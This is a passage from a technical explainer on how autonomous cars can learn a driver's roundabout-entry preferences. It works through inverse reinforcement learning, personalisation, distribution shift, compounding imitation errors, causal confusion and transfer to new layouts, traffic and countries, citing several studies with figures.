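which is $\beta$ times the average of the features, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \beta\,\Big(\mathbf{f}_D - \sum_i P_i\,\mathbf{f}_i\Big)$$

or the observed features minus the expected ones. If the driver accepts less delay than the model expected, the penalty for delay should grow. With many demonstrations, the program averages this difference over all of them and stops when the average is zero.

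Suppose the driver in the example enters. Under the model, the probability of waiting was 57%, so the expected delay was 0.57 × 6, or about 3.45 seconds, and the expected closeness was 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.13. The observed values are 0 and 0.3, so the differences are −3.45 and +0.17. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight on delay from −0.2 to about −0.54 and the weight on closeness from −5 to about −4.98. With these weights, entering scores −1.49 and waiting scores −3.27, and the probability of entering rises from 43% to about 85%.

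The new weights describe a less patient driver than the first guess did. With these weights, the driver would wait up to about 2.7 seconds to avoid a closeness of 0.3, compared with 7.5 seconds (1.5 ÷ 0.2) under the first guess.

However, the choice itself doesn't show whether the driver is impatient or relaxed about closeness, and other weights would explain the entry just as well. The delay weight moved twenty times as far because delay differed by 6 between the options and closeness by only 0.3. If the engineers had measured delay in units of 20 seconds, the same step would have moved both weights equally, by less than 0.02, and the probability of entering would have stayed at about 43%. To reduce this effect, engineers often put all the features on a common scale first. Over many steps, demonstrations in which delay and closeness vary separately provide most of the evidence for distinguishing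 the two explanations.

A large step after one observation can also produce nonsensical weights. Had the driver waited, the delay weight would have gone from −0.2 to about +0.06, implying that the driver enjoys delay. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) prevents this kind of error by not letting any weight change sign. Another common safeguard is a penalty on large weights. Without one, if the driver in the example always entered, the weights would keep growing in magnitude without limit, because no finite weights give a probability of exactly 100%.

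Once fitted, the weights are easy to interpret, which is much of their appeal. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and could express the weight for each kind of turn and road as a number of seconds. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

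### Which alternatives the driver turned down

The expected features depend on which options are in the sum. Those options serve the same purpose as refused gaps in fitting a critical gap. But nobody records the trajectories a driver rejected, and in continuous space there are infinitely many, so engineers have to generate them.

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) infer a driver's trade-offs by assuming that the driver imagines a limited number of trajectories, predicts how each will turn out, and picks one with a probability based on its score. The candidates combine high-level decisions, such as changing lane, with different speeds. At a roundabout, they might include entering at three rates of acceleration, creeping forward, and stopping.

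The mix of candidates affects the inferred weights. If a program generates nine ways of entering and one of waiting, and all ten score the same, the model's probability of entering is 90%. The weights then have to compensate for an imbalance that has nothing to do with the driver.

Engineers must also decide what to assume the other cars would have done. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation* scores each option against the partner vehicle's recorded movement, so that errors in predicting the partner don't distort the weights. This would be risky at a roundabout, where a driver may wait for a car that then turns off before reaching the entry. Scored against the recording, the wait looks like indifference to delay. Using a prediction instead avoids that mistake, provided the prediction resembles what the driver expected. A recording also cannot show how a car would have reacted to a manoeuvre that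 never happened. Huang and colleagues found that predicting these reactions was critical, including any braking the manoeuvre would force on others.

### What Berkeley researchers inferred at two roundabouts

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to real roundabout traffic from INTERACTION, a public dataset of vehicle movements. From one American roundabout, the researchers took 113 trajectories of cars crossing freely, using 80 for training and 33 for testing. From another, they took 233 pairs of cars, one trying to merge and one already circulating, using 150 pairs for training and 83 for testing. They kept only the part of each pair's recording in which the two cars were affecting each other.

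For free driving, the researchers chose four features: the squared difference from the speed limit, squared acceleration along the road, squared sideways acceleration, and squared jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). For the pairs, they added two measures of closeness. The first is the smallest distance between the two cars over the next second, assuming both hold their speed. The second is the difference between how far each car will be from the point where their paths cross. A small difference means they would arrive there together. The researchers then scaled every feature to between 0 and 1.

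Their program generates alternative trajectories by finding collision-free paths, smoothing them into paths a car can follow, and adding speed profiles, with separate sets for yielding and for going first. It also rebalances the trajectories so that no region of feature space is overcrowded. In free driving, rebalancing cut the prediction error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. With two cars, it made the drivers' real trajectories more probable under the model but did not reduce the prediction error.

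The researchers compared their method with three others, all based on maximum entropy. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard's method, from *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), replaces the average over all options with the single best-scoring trajectory. The second approximates the reward function from its local shape around what the driver did. The third, guided cost learning, uses neural networks for both the reward and the policy, and learns its own features. The researchers trained all four methods on the roundabout data, then tested them on held-back recordings and then on merging layouts that were not in the training data.

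| Prediction error (metres) | Free driving, familiar layout | Free driving, new layout | Two cars, familiar layout | Two cars, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled alternatives (the new method) | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Local approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

The new method also trained faster, taking 5 or 6 minutes compared with 21 to 30 hours for the best-trajectory method. It gave the highest probability to all 33 free-driving test trajectories, but the alternatives in that comparison came from its own sampler, which may have helped it.

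These errors are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how far a prediction was from the driver's actual path. As printed, the formula divides the combined difference over a whole trajectory by the number of time steps. If the researchers calculated it that way, a prediction that was 2 metres off throughout a ten-second trajectory would have an error of only 0.2 metres.

On the new layouts, the sampling method's free-driving error rose by a factor of 3.5, while the neural network's started much higher and rose by a factor of more than 12. With two cars, the sampling method's error barely changed. The test suggests that features chosen by people transfer better than features a network finds in 80 or 150 examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training sets were probably too small for the network. The test does not show whether inferring a reward function transfers better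 than copying actions, because the neural baseline is also a form of IRL and the study included no behaviour cloning.

The choice of features may matter more than their weights. In the 2026 study of paired vehicles, a model choosing at random would give the driver's actual choice a probability of about 1 in 118. Using the features with equal weights raised the typical probability to 1 in 44, and fitting the weights raised it to 1 in 29, even for pairs of drivers left out of the fitting. The researchers still changed several weights before running the planner. They had fitted the weights to one moment at a time, which didn't account for problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. A car at a roundabout could have a similar problem if each small hesitation scored well but the car never entered.

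A neural network can also represent rewards that no weighted sum can, such as one that penalizes closeness to other vehicles only at high speed. You et al. trained such networks in simulated motorway traffic. But a network has no short list of weights that shows how the driver trades one goal against another, which is why Huang et al. kept their reward linear.

### How to read the weights

Wu and colleagues at Berkeley set the weight on acceleration along the road at 1 and reported the others relative to it. In free driving, the weights were 0.363 for jerk, 0.14 for departure from the speed limit and 0.001 for sideways acceleration. With two cars interacting, the weights were 0.007 for jerk, 0.102 for departure from the speed limit, and 0.007 and 0.022 for the two closeness features. The researchers conclude that people care most about acceleration along the road, and that in an interaction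 they pay more attention to when the cars will reach the crossing point than to jerk.

The weights describe how drivers choose among options that were already fairly safe. The sampler had removed every path that led to a collision, and the closeness features are close to zero in most ordinary driving. These features shrink exponentially with distance, so a car 5 metres away counts for about a twentieth of one 2 metres away. The weights therefore don't show that drivers care 45 times as much about smooth acceleration as about hitting somebody.

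Something similar may explain the tiny weight on sideways acceleration, which is surprising because drivers slow down for the curve at a roundabout. The program built its speed profiles within physical limits on acceleration, so perhaps few of the alternatives took the bend much too fast. If so, a large weight wasn't needed to rule them out. An engineer who put these weights into a planner with different candidates could get a car that corners badly.

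### From the average driver to one driver

Wu and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the drivers, and they describe the result as essentially an average over the demonstrations. An average can misdescribe every driver in the data. If half the drivers always enter in the example with the 6-second wait, and the other half always wait, a single set of weights will give entering a probability of 50%, which describes an indecisive driver and fits neither group.

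The direct remedy is to fit each driver separately, as Kuderer and colleagues did in 2015 to learn individual styles. Their method finds the smooth trajectory that scores best under the current weights, compares its features with the driver's, adjusts the weights and repeats. This works well when there is one sensible manoeuvre and the method only has to learn how briskly the driver carries it out. It works less well when the driver must choose between entering and waiting. In the worked example, waiting scores best under the first guess at the weights, so the method would treat a 6-second delay as the expected value. After one update, entering scores best, the expected features equal the observed ones, and learning stops. The weights then show that this driver prefers entering, but not how strongly. If the same driver sometimes waits in the same situation, the weights will swing back and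 forth.

Huang and colleagues used the NGSIM motorway recordings to test whether to give each driver separate weights. They fitted one model per driver and another that all drivers shared. The personal models matched each driver's behaviour significantly better, and their accuracy fell only slightly on driving held back from the fitting. The researchers assumed that a driver's weights stay constant, arguing that a motorway is a simple setting. The assumption is weaker at a roundabout, where a driver who has turned down six gaps may value a second of delay differently than on arrival.

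Estimating one driver's weights requires demonstrations from that driver, and there are few of them. One way to work with so little data is to estimate fewer parameters. *SocialTraj* (2025), a method for predicting other vehicles' movements, describes each driver by a single angle representing social value orientation (roughly, how the driver balances their own interests against other people's). The program can estimate this angle from a single observed trajectory. But two drivers with the same angle may still weigh jerk against delay differently, and the method cannot represent that difference.

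### Starting from a typical driver

Another response is to start with what is known about drivers in general and move towards the individual as evidence arrives. *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this. Its planner has four goals: stay near the centre of the lane, hold a target speed, limit acceleration and keep a distance from other vehicles. The system learns how far the driver tolerates missing each goal, instead of learning weights. A low tolerance corresponds to a heavy weight. An earlier version, tested with four drivers in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019), did not start from a typical driver.

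For the settings that describe comfort and distance, the blend after $T$ minutes of driving is

$$\theta = \frac{T^2}{T^2+25}\,\theta_{\text{own}} + \frac{25}{T^2+25}\,\theta_{\text{typical}}$$

After one minute the driver's own estimate counts for 4%, after five minutes 50%, after ten 80% and after thirty 97%.

Five people drove a simulated two-lane oval track whose bends had a radius of about 54 metres. Each drove for 15 minutes on an empty road and 15 minutes among seven slow vehicles. The fastest, Driver 3, had professional test-driver training. With its typical settings, the planner took the bends at 36 km/h. After learning from 5, 10 and 30 minutes of Driver 3's driving, it took them at 41, 48 and 49 km/h. The planner for the most cautious driver took them at 25 km/h, and when two slow vehicles blocked both lanes, it braked earliest and kept the largest distance. The planner always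 worked within safety limits that the learning could not change.

The researchers then ran the planners on circles of other sizes. With a radius of 25 metres, which is in the range of a real roundabout, the cautious driver's planner slowed to 13.8 km/h, while Driver 3's planner still went round at 48.2 km/h. That implies a sideways acceleration of about 7.2 metres per second squared, roughly twice as much as in the training bends and more than twice what any of the other four people reached in their hardest cornering. The system had inferred that Driver 3 had very little tolerance for departing from the target speed, and it applied this to a much tighter bend. The inference is consistent with Driver 3's hardest cornering, but Driver 3 never drove a bend that tight, so nobody knows whether they would have slowed down.

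Minutes are also a crude measure of evidence, because half an hour on a motorway provides almost no information about which gaps a person accepts at a roundabout. It would be better to weight the driver's data by the number of relevant decisions. Suppose critical gaps in the population average 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the uncertainty in one driver's estimate after $n$ decisions is $1.3/\sqrt{n}$ seconds, as in the earlier example. The standard way of combining the population average with the driver's estimate gives the driver's estimate a weight of about $n/(n+7)$. After seven decisions, the car would use a value halfway between the two. If 20 decisions give an estimate of 3.5 seconds, the car should use about 3.6.

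### Several kinds of driver

A single typical driver is a poor starting point if people fall into distinct groups. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, therefore learned a range of reward functions. They trained on 210 trajectories of cars driving freely through a German and an American roundabout, and tested on another 60. The reward functions used three features: acceleration, jerk, and departure from a desired speed based on the curve.

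In one version, an algorithm sorted the trajectories into three groups by their features, and the researchers fitted one set of weights to each group. In another, they fitted weights to each trajectory separately. To predict a new car's movement, the program used a brief observation of the car to find the most similar recorded trajectories, then averaged their weights, giving closer matches more influence. The average error was 9.91 metres with a single set of weights for all drivers, 8.67 with three groups and 6.46 with averaging over similar trajectories.

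In artificial data without noise, the single most similar trajectory gave the best predictions. With real drivers, using the 19 most similar trajectories worked best, because the recordings were noisy and sparse. So one passage through a roundabout is a poor guide to a person's weights, and adding data from similar drivers helps. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers reported results for the number of similar trajectories that worked best.

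Ten students who knew the field also watched videos of the results. Their descriptions of the three groups, such as holding a desired speed or minimising acceleration, largely agreed with the learned weights. They also judged that the new predictions mimicked real drivers better than those from a single reward function. But the method does not follow a person across several runs, so a group might consist of cautious people or of ordinary people on a cautious day. To personalise a car, engineers could start with the groups, then use the owner's repeated runs to find which one fits and how far the owner departs from it.

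### Learning a driver's preferences as a vector

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) replaces the short list of weights with a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning a neural network learns in training. Thirty people each drove 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, and answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One network turns the answers into a vector, and another does the same with a stretch of driving. Training makes the two vectors more similar when they belong to the same person and less similar when they don't. An end-to-end driving network takes the questionnaire vector as an extra input, and further training rewards it for driving as that person did. The method personalises the driving by making small corrections to the speed and steering that the underlying network proposes.

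The researchers aligned the system with 25 of the drivers and held out five. They grouped all the drivers into clusters by their past driving, then measured how often the car's driving fell in the right person's cluster. It did so on 92% of test routes for two drivers from the training group and 83% for two of the new drivers, a difference of one route out of 12 per driver. An alternative system, which adjusts the balance between speed and comfort for each user, scored 25% to 58% for the same four people. Ten evaluators also compared the car's driving with each person's own recordings and rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10.

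Landing in the right cluster is easier than driving like a particular person, because a car that reproduced only the group's style would also score well. The system also gets a new driver's vector from the questionnaire, not from runs, so it has to guess how that person drives from how people with similar answers drove, with 25 people to learn from. All the tests were in simulation, and the listed scenarios included merging and turning across traffic but no roundabouts.

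The system uses an explicit reward function for spoken requests such as "I'm late for work". A large language model sets the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review them. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed for one driver's profile from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second and lowered the overall driving score from 95 to 84. But the driver's long-term preferences are still stored in the vector, so nobody can look up how many seconds of delay the driver would accept to avoid squeezing into a gap.

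## Carrying the strategy to new roundabouts, traffic and drivers

Someone who records a hundred runs on the way to work may use only two or three roundabouts, mostly at the same hour. The car will have to drive in places and conditions missing from the recordings. Engineers call this *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those where it is used.

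The next roundabout may have a different layout, such as five arms or an uphill entry. The traffic may differ, for instance if there are cyclists among the cars at a familiar junction. Local rules and customs change at a border. The driver may change, if the owner's partner borrows the car or a manufacturer applies one driver's strategy to everybody.

The strategy can carry over to a new roundabout layout only if it uses measurements that mean the same thing at every roundabout. To handle new traffic, the car needs experience of each kind of road user and a way to combine what it has learned about them. When the rules change, engineers must be able to replace the old rule without altering the driver's preferences. To adapt the strategy to a new driver, they need to know which parts of it most people share.

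### Why a gap travels better than a place

Suppose a driver regularly uses one roundabout, where traffic circulates at 8 metres per second. The driver enters from a standstill whenever the next circulating car is at least 3.5 seconds away. At that speed, a car 3.5 seconds away is 28 metres away, level with a particular exit. Three rules then fit the recordings equally well: enter if no car has passed that exit, enter if no car is within 28 metres, or enter if the gap is at least 3.5 seconds.

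The first rule is useless at other roundabouts because their exits are in different places. To compare the second and third rules, we assume the entering car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until it matches the speed of the circulating car, which stays constant. The table gives the smallest distance between the fronts of the two cars.

| Circulating speed | Entering at 28 metres | Entering at 3.5 seconds |
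|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 22 m | 11 m |
| 8 m/s | 12 m | 12 m |
| 12 m/s | collision | 6 m |

The fixed distance makes the car too cautious at the slow roundabout, and at the fast one it causes a crash unless the other driver brakes. The time gap works better because it accounts for the other car's speed. But at 12 metres per second the cars still end up 6 metres apart, with only about 1.5 metres between bumpers, because the entering car needs longer to get up to speed. The driver would presumably want a longer gap there, but recordings from one slow roundabout can't show how much longer.

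Wu and colleagues' transfer test points the same way, since features chosen by people held up on new layouts far better than features that a network found for itself. (A feature that travels well will also carry an unsafe habit to new places.)

### How small mistakes compound

Even at a familiar roundabout, a cloned policy can create its own distribution shift, because each action affects the situation the car faces next. Suppose the driver always reaches the line at 10 mph or less, but the cloned car brakes slightly late and arrives at 13 mph. No recorded run includes that speed at that point, so the policy has little data to guide it and may brake too weakly. If it does, the car stops with its nose in the circulating lane, where the driver never stopped, and the recordings help even less.

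In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average share of decisions that the policy gets wrong in situations from the driver's own runs, and let $T$ be the number of decisions in a passage. Each decision can cost at most 1. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cites their result, which bounds the expected total cost $J$:

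$$J(\text{cloned policy}) \le J(\text{driver}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

At ten decisions a second, a ten-second passage has $T = 100$ decisions. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, the equivalent of ten wrong decisions out of a hundred.

The square appears because a longer passage gives the car more chances to make a mistake and more decisions to get wrong afterwards. At one error per thousand decisions, a passage of a hundred decisions contains 0.1 errors on average. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first decision. The car then has a 10% chance of getting all hundred decisions wrong, which makes an average of 10 errors. If the risk is spread evenly over the passage and the car still gets everything wrong after its first mistake, the average is about 5.

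The remedy is to train the policy on the situations the car itself gets into. In DAgger, a method published by Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, the learner drives while the expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The learner retrains on the enlarged dataset and drives again. Suppose the policy then errs once in a thousand decisions in the situations it gets into. A passage of 100 decisions contains $T\varepsilon$ = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 errors on average, because the error rate already includes errors that follow an earlier mistake. If the passage is twice as long, this figure doubles to 0.2, while the quadratic bound quadruples to 40.

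The linear figure is a number of errors. It becomes a bound on harm when multiplied by the most harm one error can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. That harm is small for braking slightly late and very large for pulling out in front of a lorry.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, note that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections. Corrections are awkward for a car's owner to supply because the car has to get into a bad position first, which nobody should arrange on a public road. Qu and colleagues create the failures in simulation, using partly trained agents and scripted disturbances. An expert then labels every situation with the right action and an estimate of how well things should go from there. In their main simulator the expert is a trained program, so it can label as many situations as they like. An owner labelling situations on a screen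 would get through far fewer, and might choose different actions than at the wheel.

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and real policies can do much better. Kieto trained a policy by behaviour cloning in the CARLA simulator. It makes 1,200 decisions a minute, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the bound for one minute is 1,440 wrong decisions, more than the policy makes in total. Yet the policy drove for hours on empty roads without a collision, and Kieto saw it leave the lane and steer back. Each training recording had started up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off the centre of the lane, so the data included small corrections. Kieto suggests that these may have carried over to larger deviations, but hasn't tested this. Lane-keeping also leaves more room for error, because a car that drifts usually has time to steer back, while a car that has entered a 2-second gap may not.

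### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict the driver's choices correctly for the wrong reason. Qu and colleagues describe this problem, *causal confusion*, as relying on things that correlate with the expert's action instead of on what causes it.

A camera-based policy could learn the wrong cue from a pedestrian crossing on the arm to the right of the driver's usual entry. When the crossing's light turns red, traffic from that arm stops, and a few seconds later a gap reaches the driver, who is watching the cars and enters. The policy receives images of the light as well as the cars, so "enter shortly after the light turns red" may fit the recordings as well as "enter when the gap is long enough". If the policy learns the first rule, the car might wait indefinitely at a roundabout with no crossing, or pull out in front of somebody at one where the crossing is on the left.

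More runs at the same entry won't fix this, because the light and the gap nearly always match there. But an engineer can replay a scene in a simulator with the light changed and the cars left alone. If the policy's decision changes, the policy was using the light. The engineer can also give the policy only a short list of features, such as the gap and the car's own speed. That removes the light, but it also removes cues that good drivers use, such as a circulating car slowing for its exit.

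A policy can also learn to rely on the car's own recent behaviour. When a driver waits for ten seconds and then moves off, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right in 300 of 301 video frames. It would score 99.7% on the recording but never enter the roundabout. Kieto gave the policy no record of its past controls, but did give it the car's recent speeds. During both recording and driving, the camera could also see guide points that the simulator drew along the lane, so the policy may have been following them to some extent.

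### New layouts

The clearest measurements of how a learned policy performs at a new roundabout come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error without copying a driver. In *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari (2020) trained a network to enter a simulated copy of one three-entry roundabout. The network received simplified pictures of the 50-metre square around the car, showing the drivable area, the planned path, the other vehicles and the stop line. At each step it classified entry as permitted, not permitted or requiring caution.

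On the training roundabout, the car reached its goal in 98.9% of attempts and crashed in 1.1%. On a larger roundabout of a different shape, it reached its goal in 91.0% and crashed in 8.5%, nearly eight times as often. A car that always entered without looking would have crashed in 32.4% of attempts there, so some of what the network had learned transferred. The larger roundabout also held more vehicles, so the layout may not explain the whole increase in crashes.

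The obvious response is to train on more roundabouts. Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi (2020), in *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried that on the same unseen roundabout, this time without a time limit:

| Training | Reached goal | Crashed | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One roundabout | 90.7% | 9.3% | 103 |
| Five roundabouts | 89.1% | 10.9% | 100 |
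| Four, plus a fifth to select the best version | 95.2% | 4.8% | 108 |
| Five, with noise | 97.9% | 2.1% | 116 |
| Four plus one, with noise | 99.1% | 0.9% | 137 |

Training on five roundabouts did not by itself work better on new ones than training on one, even though the network did well on all five. Adding noise and choosing the version of the network that performed best on a roundabout outside the training set did help. The noise consisted of errors in the positions and sizes of other vehicles, vehicles that briefly disappeared, bent paths, and entry lanes that changed shape every 1,000 attempts. The safest version took a third more steps than the original, so part of the improvement may come from more cautious driving.

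That version then drove a real car into a roundabout in Parma more than 100 times in city traffic without an error. The training set had included a copy of this roundabout, so the test covered the move from simulation to the road but not a new layout. The version trained on one roundabout kept changing its decisions on real sensor data, and the researchers judged it unfit for the test.

Noise, such as changes to the shape of the entry lane, is harder to use with a human teacher. A reinforcement-learning program can try the changed lane and learn what works there. A driver's recorded choice was a response to the lane the driver saw, so if an engineer makes that lane much narrower, nobody knows whether the driver would still have entered.

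It is usually better to plan what demonstrations cover. Kieto first trained a policy on about seven minutes of manual driving and reported that it followed the road but crashed in about one run in ten. A later policy learned from 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. For every starting point on two small-town maps, a program worked out which turns were possible at the next junction, let the autopilot drive for 30 seconds, and kept the recording only if the car had made a turn that was still needed. This policy also drove in a town that was not in its training data, on a curved multi-lane road unlike anything in the training towns.

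This is encouraging but weak evidence about coverage. Kieto didn't count failures or distances, there was no other traffic, and the amount of data grew along with its variety. The policy also received the path of the lane ahead, computed from an exact map. This path is available in any simulated town, and it may account for much of the transfer.

One finding applies directly to roundabout recordings. Although the program balanced the turns, 89% of the training examples were still of driving straight, because most of each 30-second recording was approach and departure. Errors on right turns stayed about twice as large as errors on straights. Forty roundabout runs may likewise contain few examples of some choices, and none of staying on for the third exit if the driver is a commuter who always takes the second.

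### New mixtures of traffic

When road users appear in a new combination, the car has to build its response from familiar parts. Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations*, using a parked vehicle that might be hiding a pedestrian. In a simulator, 24 people drove past a van or a truck, parked close to the lane or well clear of it, on a one-way or a two-way road, which made eight variants. In 30% of runs, a pedestrian walked out from behind the vehicle, and all but one driver hit the pedestrian at least once. The researchers discarded the runs with collisions.

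They described each remaining run by the car's position relative to the parked vehicle instead of on the map, and fitted one model per variant. The output is a range of speeds and positions across the road for the next five seconds. For two parked vehicles in a row, the program follows the first model to the end of the first vehicle, then joins it smoothly to the second model. If the vehicles overlap, it switches midway between them.

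Parashar and colleagues judged the results by eye. The ranges for several vehicles in sequence looked realistic and free of collisions, but the method failed when the vehicles overlapped heavily. Each model keeps the car a certain distance from one hazard, and several models together can leave it nowhere to go. The researchers believe that people treat a group of hazards differently from a single one. If so, demonstrations with single hazards can't show how to handle a group. A driver entering a roundabout between a cyclist and a lorry has a similar problem, because there may not be enough room to give each the usual distance.

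A more recent test did count crashes. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles, either all cars or all bicycles, then tested them on mixtures of the two. The 320,000 demonstrations came from two trained agents, one for each kind of traffic, and included only successful runs.

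| Policy | Crashes with mixed traffic |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, much larger network | 37.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.0 |
| Diffusion model | 20.0 |

The diffusion model also learns by imitation. It starts with random numbers and gradually removes noise until it has a plausible sequence of situations and actions. The car carries out the first action, and the model plans again. The model also receives the types of the surrounding vehicles through a separate part of the network. The model's size doesn't explain the result, because a cloning network about as large did no better than a small one. The figures are averages of total crashes over three repetitions, so they can be used to compare the methods but aren't crash rates.

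So two policies that learn from successful demonstrations can react very differently to the same new mixture. Even the better one had more than half as many crashes as ordinary cloning, although its training data included many cars and many bicycles. Duan and colleagues add that the model has difficulty with kinds of object that are missing from training. If the owner met no cyclists while recording, the car would have the same problem with cyclists, and the missing examples would have to come from other drivers.

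### New rules and customs

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) compiles driving rules and customs for six countries, and the main rule at roundabouts is the same in all six: an entering car should give way to circulating traffic. The countries differ in which side of the road people drive on, what other road users are present, and how reliably people obey the rules.

| Country | Drives on the | Roundabout entry |
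|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | left | Roundabouts common, strong norm of giving way |
| United States | right | Roundabouts less common, drivers inconsistent |
| China | right | Scooters may cut in at the entry |
| Japan | left | Roundabouts less common, rules clear |
| Singapore | left | Clear markings, high compliance |
| India | left | Mixed traffic, weak compliance, many large roundabouts now have signals |

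These are brief summaries based on sources such as Wikipedia and earlier research, not measurements of behaviour, but they show which parts of a strategy would carry over to another country. The rule "Give way to a car from the right" works in Britain but fails in the United States, where circulating traffic comes from the left. "Give way if the next circulating vehicle is less than 3.5 seconds away" works in both countries. The Leicestershire system, which filmed through a car's right-hand window, would film the wrong side in the United States.

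Expectations about whether other drivers will give way are harder to carry over. A British driver already on the roundabout may keep a steady speed when a car approaches an entry, assuming it will stop. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a place where many drivers don't give way. To adjust, a car that has learned from this driver needs an estimate of how often people there yield, which its owner's recordings from home can't provide.

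Ma and colleagues used their rules to write 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes to test vision-language models. The models had to work out the local rules without being told the country. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models tested, correctly answered 97.0% of the American questions about perceiving the scene, but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. Its Japanese score rose to 82.4% when the prompt included the relevant rule, so the model could often make sense of the scene and mainly lacked the rule.

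That is a reason to supply local rules separately instead of relying on a network to have learned them. The car could take the driving side and the priority rule from a map or a national rulebook, and learn from the driver only which gaps to accept. But the rule has to be the right one. When the researchers gave another model, InternVL3-8B, an irrelevant rule from the same country, its score on perception questions fell from 88.3% to 62.7%.

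They also trained models to give the same answers without the rule as they would with it, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 57.9% to 75.7%. The training used the test's 5,053 questions, though not their correct answers, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and choosing the right answer about a roundabout is much easier than driving through one.

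### A different driver

To test whether preferences learned from some people also fit others, researchers must keep all of the test people's data out of training. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* does this, though with small single-seat electric vehicles in office corridors. Ten pairs of people drove side by side while talking, for 409 minutes in total. The researchers fitted the reward weights ten times, each time leaving out one pair and testing the weights on that pair.

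For each recorded moment, the model ranked every action the vehicle could have taken next. On a scale where 1 is the top of the ranking and 0.5 is chance, the actual choices of the pair left out of training averaged 0.898, with averages for individual pairs ranging from 0.848 to 0.934. Preferences learned from nine pairs therefore described the tenth quite well. But everyone had the same instructions, the same kind of vehicle and the same speed limiter, and roundabouts probably give people more room to differ.

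A good ranking at single moments also didn't make the planner drive like a person. In simulation it matched the drivers' speed, but its two vehicles stayed about 1.16 metres apart sideways, while every human pair switched every few seconds between a close diagonal formation and a wide side-by-side one. The reward function could represent only one preferred distance, which fell between the two. Likewise, if a driver either rolls into a roundabout or stops completely, a single preferred approach speed would produce a hesitant roll that the driver never uses.

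The researchers also ran the planner through four new arrangements of cones that no person had driven. In 24 runs, neither vehicle touched a wall or a cone, although two runs ended with one vehicle stopped, waiting for the other to reverse out of a corner. The lack of collisions was due in large part to fixed rules outside the reward function, which block any move that would leave a vehicle without room to brake. So the result doesn't show that the learned preferences alone were safe in new surroundings.

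If weights fitted to nine pairs predict the tenth, they mostly capture what people have in common, which is only partly useful for a car that is meant to drive like its owner. To show that a model has learned one person's strategy, researchers need to compare it with a model of everybody else, as Huang and colleagues did on motorways. At roundabouts, researchers could fit one model to the owner's first thirty runs and another to other people's runs, then test which better predicts the owner's next ten.

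## Whether a driver's behaviour shows what the driver wants

The methods described so far treat a driver's choices as evidence of what the driver wants, an idea that economists call *revealed preference*. If someone regularly enters a roundabout when the next car is 3 seconds away, a car that learns from their driving will treat 3-second gaps as acceptable to them, allowing for some random error, and will take such gaps when they are its passenger.

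A driver's behaviour can misrepresent what the driver wants in two ways. People may want to be driven differently from how they drive, which researchers can test by having them ride as passengers. They may also make a consistent mistake at the wheel, which more recordings may never reveal.

### What people prefer as passengers

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route that included lane changes and turns at lights. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the car performed some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They didn't know their own driving was among the four. The researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the tasks, and by smoothing out some of the wobble in the steering.

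The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (t = −2.58, p = 0.012). With about 60 pairs of scores, that is a modest difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task.

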